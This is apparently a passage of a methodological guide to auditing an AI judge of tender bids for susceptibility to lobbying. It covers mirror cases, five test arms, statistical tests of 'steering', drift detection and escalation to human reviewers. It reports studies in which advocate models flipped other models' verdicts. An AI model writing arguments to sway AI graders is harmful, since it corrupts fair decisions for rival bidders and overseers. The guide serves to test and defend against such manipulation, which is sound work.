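disagreement = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × (variance of x between raters)

If five raters are sure that a bid passes and five are sure that it fails, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. If none of the ten can tell, the first part is 1 and the second is 0. The audit needs cases with a high second part because those have competing readings, whereas a high first part suggests a gap in the rules.

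### Recording the reading

A judge that changes its verdict may have become more lenient in general rather than adopted the new reading of the criterion. The judge's explanation is weak evidence either way. A better test adds a mirror case, in which each reading gives the opposite verdict from the one it gave in the first case.

For the tender, the mirror case to a subsidiary with a separate team is an outside laboratory where the bidder's own engineers run the tests. The laboratory passes if the word "independent" means separate ownership and fails if the word means a separate team. The judge receives each case in a separate call, with the same argument.

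| What the judge is doing | Subsidiary with a separate team | Outside laboratory, bidder's engineers | No tests at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring separate ownership | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Requiring a separate team | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Marking leniently | Met | Met | Unmet, or met if very lenient |

The judge should also write its definition in a fixed field in every arm of the test. The operator should record the reading as unknown if the definition contradicts the verdicts, or if the definition is unclear and the criterion has no mirror case.

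### Five arms

Every case goes through five arms, each with the same rubric and submission.

| Arm | What the judge receives in addition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Shows the reading it adopts by itself |
| Exact repeat | Nothing, in a second run | Measures ordinary variation |
| Neutral reconsideration | A request to look again, with text that favours neither side | Measures the effect of being asked |
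| Favourable advocate | An argument for the reading on which the submission passes | Measures lobbying by the submitter |
| Unfavourable advocate | An argument for the other reading | Measures lobbying by a rival |

The operator has to run the repeat arm for each judge because ordinary variation differs so much between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts on exact repeats, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

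The neutral text should be about as long as the arguments and appear in the same place, since even irrelevant text can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and committee notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed. The arguments should go wherever a real party could put them, whether in the submission, a separate brief or an appeal.

### Stronger and weaker advocates

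A steering figure depends on both the judge and the advocate, so the audit should test at least three strengths of advocacy: a bare statement of the preferred reading, an argument from a cheap model, and the best of many drafts from a strong model, chosen by testing the drafts on other judges. If steering rises sharply from the first to the third, a party that can spend more on drafting will have an advantage.

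The advocates should also come from more than one developer. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Opus, as an advocate, flipped 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those from other developers' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning flipped only 19% of its own and 36% of those from other developers' models. Using only the judge's own model as the advocate could therefore make some judges look much harder to lobby than they are.

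### Cases with one correct reading

The audit also needs some cases where the criterion's writers have settled its meaning, so that the operator can distinguish a judge that weighs arguments from one that rejects them all. In these cases, one advocate argues for the correct reading and another for the wrong one, and the operator measures how often each persuades the judge.

Suppose two judges both show little steering on the ambiguous cases. The first corrects 70% of its wrong readings after a good argument and abandons 8% of its right ones after a bad argument. For the second, the figures are 6% and 5%. The first judge can distinguish good arguments from bad ones, while the second rarely changes its reading after either kind.

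The first rate is hard to measure because it covers only cases the judge gets wrong. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 such cases, only 20 are left, and a correction rate of 60% would have a margin of error of 21 points. The operator can add cases that the judge got wrong in a pilot. The judge would get some of those right on a second run anyway, so only corrections beyond those in the neutral arm should count.

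### A worked example

An operator runs the audit with 200 ambiguous cases and gets these results.

| Arm | Cases with the favourable reading | Share | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 40% | |
| Exact repeat | 80 | 40% | |
| Neutral reconsideration | 84 | 42% | |
| Favourable advocate | 130 | 65% | +23 points |
| Unfavourable advocate | 50 | 25% | −17 points |

Steering is the difference from the neutral arm. Comparing with the baseline instead would give +25 and −15, and would credit the advocates with a shift that came from just asking the judge to look again.

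If the arms were independent samples, the standard error of the first figure would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) = 0.049

and the 95% interval would be 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±9.5 points. Steering by the favourable advocate would then lie between 13.5 and 32.5 points. The interval for the unfavourable advocate would be about ±9.1 points.

On a 20-point criterion, steering of 23 percentage points is worth 4.6 points to the average bidder. In at least 80 of the 200 cases, the reading depends on which advocate wrote to the judge.

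### Pairing the arms

The same 200 cases appear in each arm, so the arms are not independent. In some cases the judge tends to choose the favourable reading whatever it is told. A paired analysis removes this variation between cases by comparing each case with itself across arms.

Suppose that, compared with the neutral arm, the favourable advocate moved 50 cases to the favourable reading and 4 away from it. The net change is still 46 cases, or 23 points. The standard error is now

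√((54/200 − 0.23²) / 200) = 0.033

which gives an interval of ±6.5 points instead of ±9.5, with no additional calls to the judge. Dutta and Moharir used McNemar's test for their paired verdicts. It ignores the cases that stayed the same and asks whether the 50 and the 4 differ by more than chance would allow.

### Cases that share a criterion

Ten cases about the word "independent" provide less information than ten cases about different criteria, since one good argument may win all of them. If each criterion has m cases and their changes have a correlation of ρ, the interval grows by a factor of

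√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 criteria, ten cases each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.92, which widens ±6.5 points to ±12.4. The steering is still clearly above zero, but it could be from about 11 to 35 points.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated this correction for three real benchmarks with related questions and found standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the uncorrected ones. An operator who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole criteria, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Several drafts of an argument about the same case also belong in the same cluster. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

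### How many cases a five-point effect needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, it becomes

cases = 7.85 × (share of cases that change − effect²) / effect²

where the share counts changes in both directions. For a five-point effect, the answer depends heavily on that share.

| Share of cases that change | One case per criterion | Ten cases per criterion, correlation 0.3 |
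|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | about 1,130 |
| 27%, as in the example | 840 | about 3,110 |

An analysis that treats the arms as independent would need about 1,550 cases, even with one case per criterion. Weng and colleagues planned for a five-point effect with 300 cases, each tested under several rewordings. The smallest effect that the 200 cases in the example can reliably detect is about 10 points at best.

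Running each arm several times helps if the judge is erratic. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduced the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs can't make up for having too few criteria. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

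Failing to detect steering does not show that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by setting in advance the largest effect that counts as negligible. Suppose the operator sets this limit at five points, and 10 of 200 independent cases move in each direction. The interval is then 0 ± 4.4 points, which is within the limit, so the judge passes. If 27 cases move in each direction, the interval is 0 ± 7.2 points, which extends past the limit, so the operator needs more cases.

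### Signs of lobbying in a judge already in use

If the model, prompt and rubric stay fixed and the judge keeps no record of earlier cases, repeated appeals can't gradually change how it interprets the criteria. If its interpretations drift anyway, its inputs must have changed. To find out what changed, the operator can regrade two sets of cases every month: a sealed set from the audit, without arguments, and a sample of live cases with the arguments removed.

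| Sealed cases | Live cases without the arguments | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | The drift disappears | Arguments in the submissions |
| Steady | The drift remains | Different kinds of submission |
| Also drifting | Either result | A change in the model, prompt or stored examples |

Norman and colleagues warn that companies update the models they host, sometimes without telling anyone. Stored examples are a more direct opening for lobbying than these updates. If an operator adds successful appeals to the prompt as precedents, parties that appeal often will gradually shape how the judge interprets the criteria for everyone else.

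The operator should therefore compare frequent appellants with other parties. Suppose each group has 300 cases on disputed criteria in the first quarter and 300 more a year later. The share of favourable readings rises from 42% to 58% for frequent appellants and from 40% to 41% for everyone else. Frequent appellants have therefore gained 15 points more than the other parties, with a margin of error of about ±11 points. With 150 cases per group, the margin would be ±16 points, too wide to rule out chance. It would be wider still if several cases came from the same company.

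A gain like this can also occur without lobbying, because companies that appeal often may learn what the criterion requires and submit better bids. If the gain disappears when the operator removes the companies' arguments, lobbying is the more likely cause. Other signs of lobbying are that successful bids from unrelated companies use the same unusual definition, and that pass rates rise on disputed criteria but not on clear ones. If the judge is also used to train models, a rising exploitation rate is another warning sign.

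### When to send a case to a person

No study has established thresholds for this, so the operator has to set them based on the audit and the number of reviewers available. The judge's stated confidence is of little use, since Dutta and Moharir found that it was high even for verdicts that were easily reversed.

When a case depends on a disputed criterion, the operator can have the judge hear each advocate separately and send the case to a person if the judge's two readings differ. In the worked example, at least 40% of such cases would go to a person. If one bid in ten raises a disputed criterion, people would review at least 4% of all bids.

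A cheaper rule is to run a second model without advocates and send cases for review when the two models disagree. Weng and colleagues found that different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, so a second model should catch some of the first one's unstable verdicts. It will miss any misreading that both models share.

The operator can also set a limit for the judge as a whole. Weng and colleagues decided before their test that an effect above five points would matter in practice. Under that limit, a judge could decide disputed criteria alone if the whole interval for steering lies within five points of zero. If the whole interval lies beyond five points, as it does in the example even after clustering, every argument about a reading should go to the official who interprets the criteria. Otherwise, the operator should test more cases, and people should decide the disputed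 ones in the meantime. Ten cases are too few to set a separate limit for each criterion, because the interval would be about ±29 points.

A judge that does well on average can still get a decisive case wrong. In the tender, who wins the contract depends entirely on how the judge reads "independent". A person should decide any case in which a different reading would change the winner, however well the judge did in the audit.
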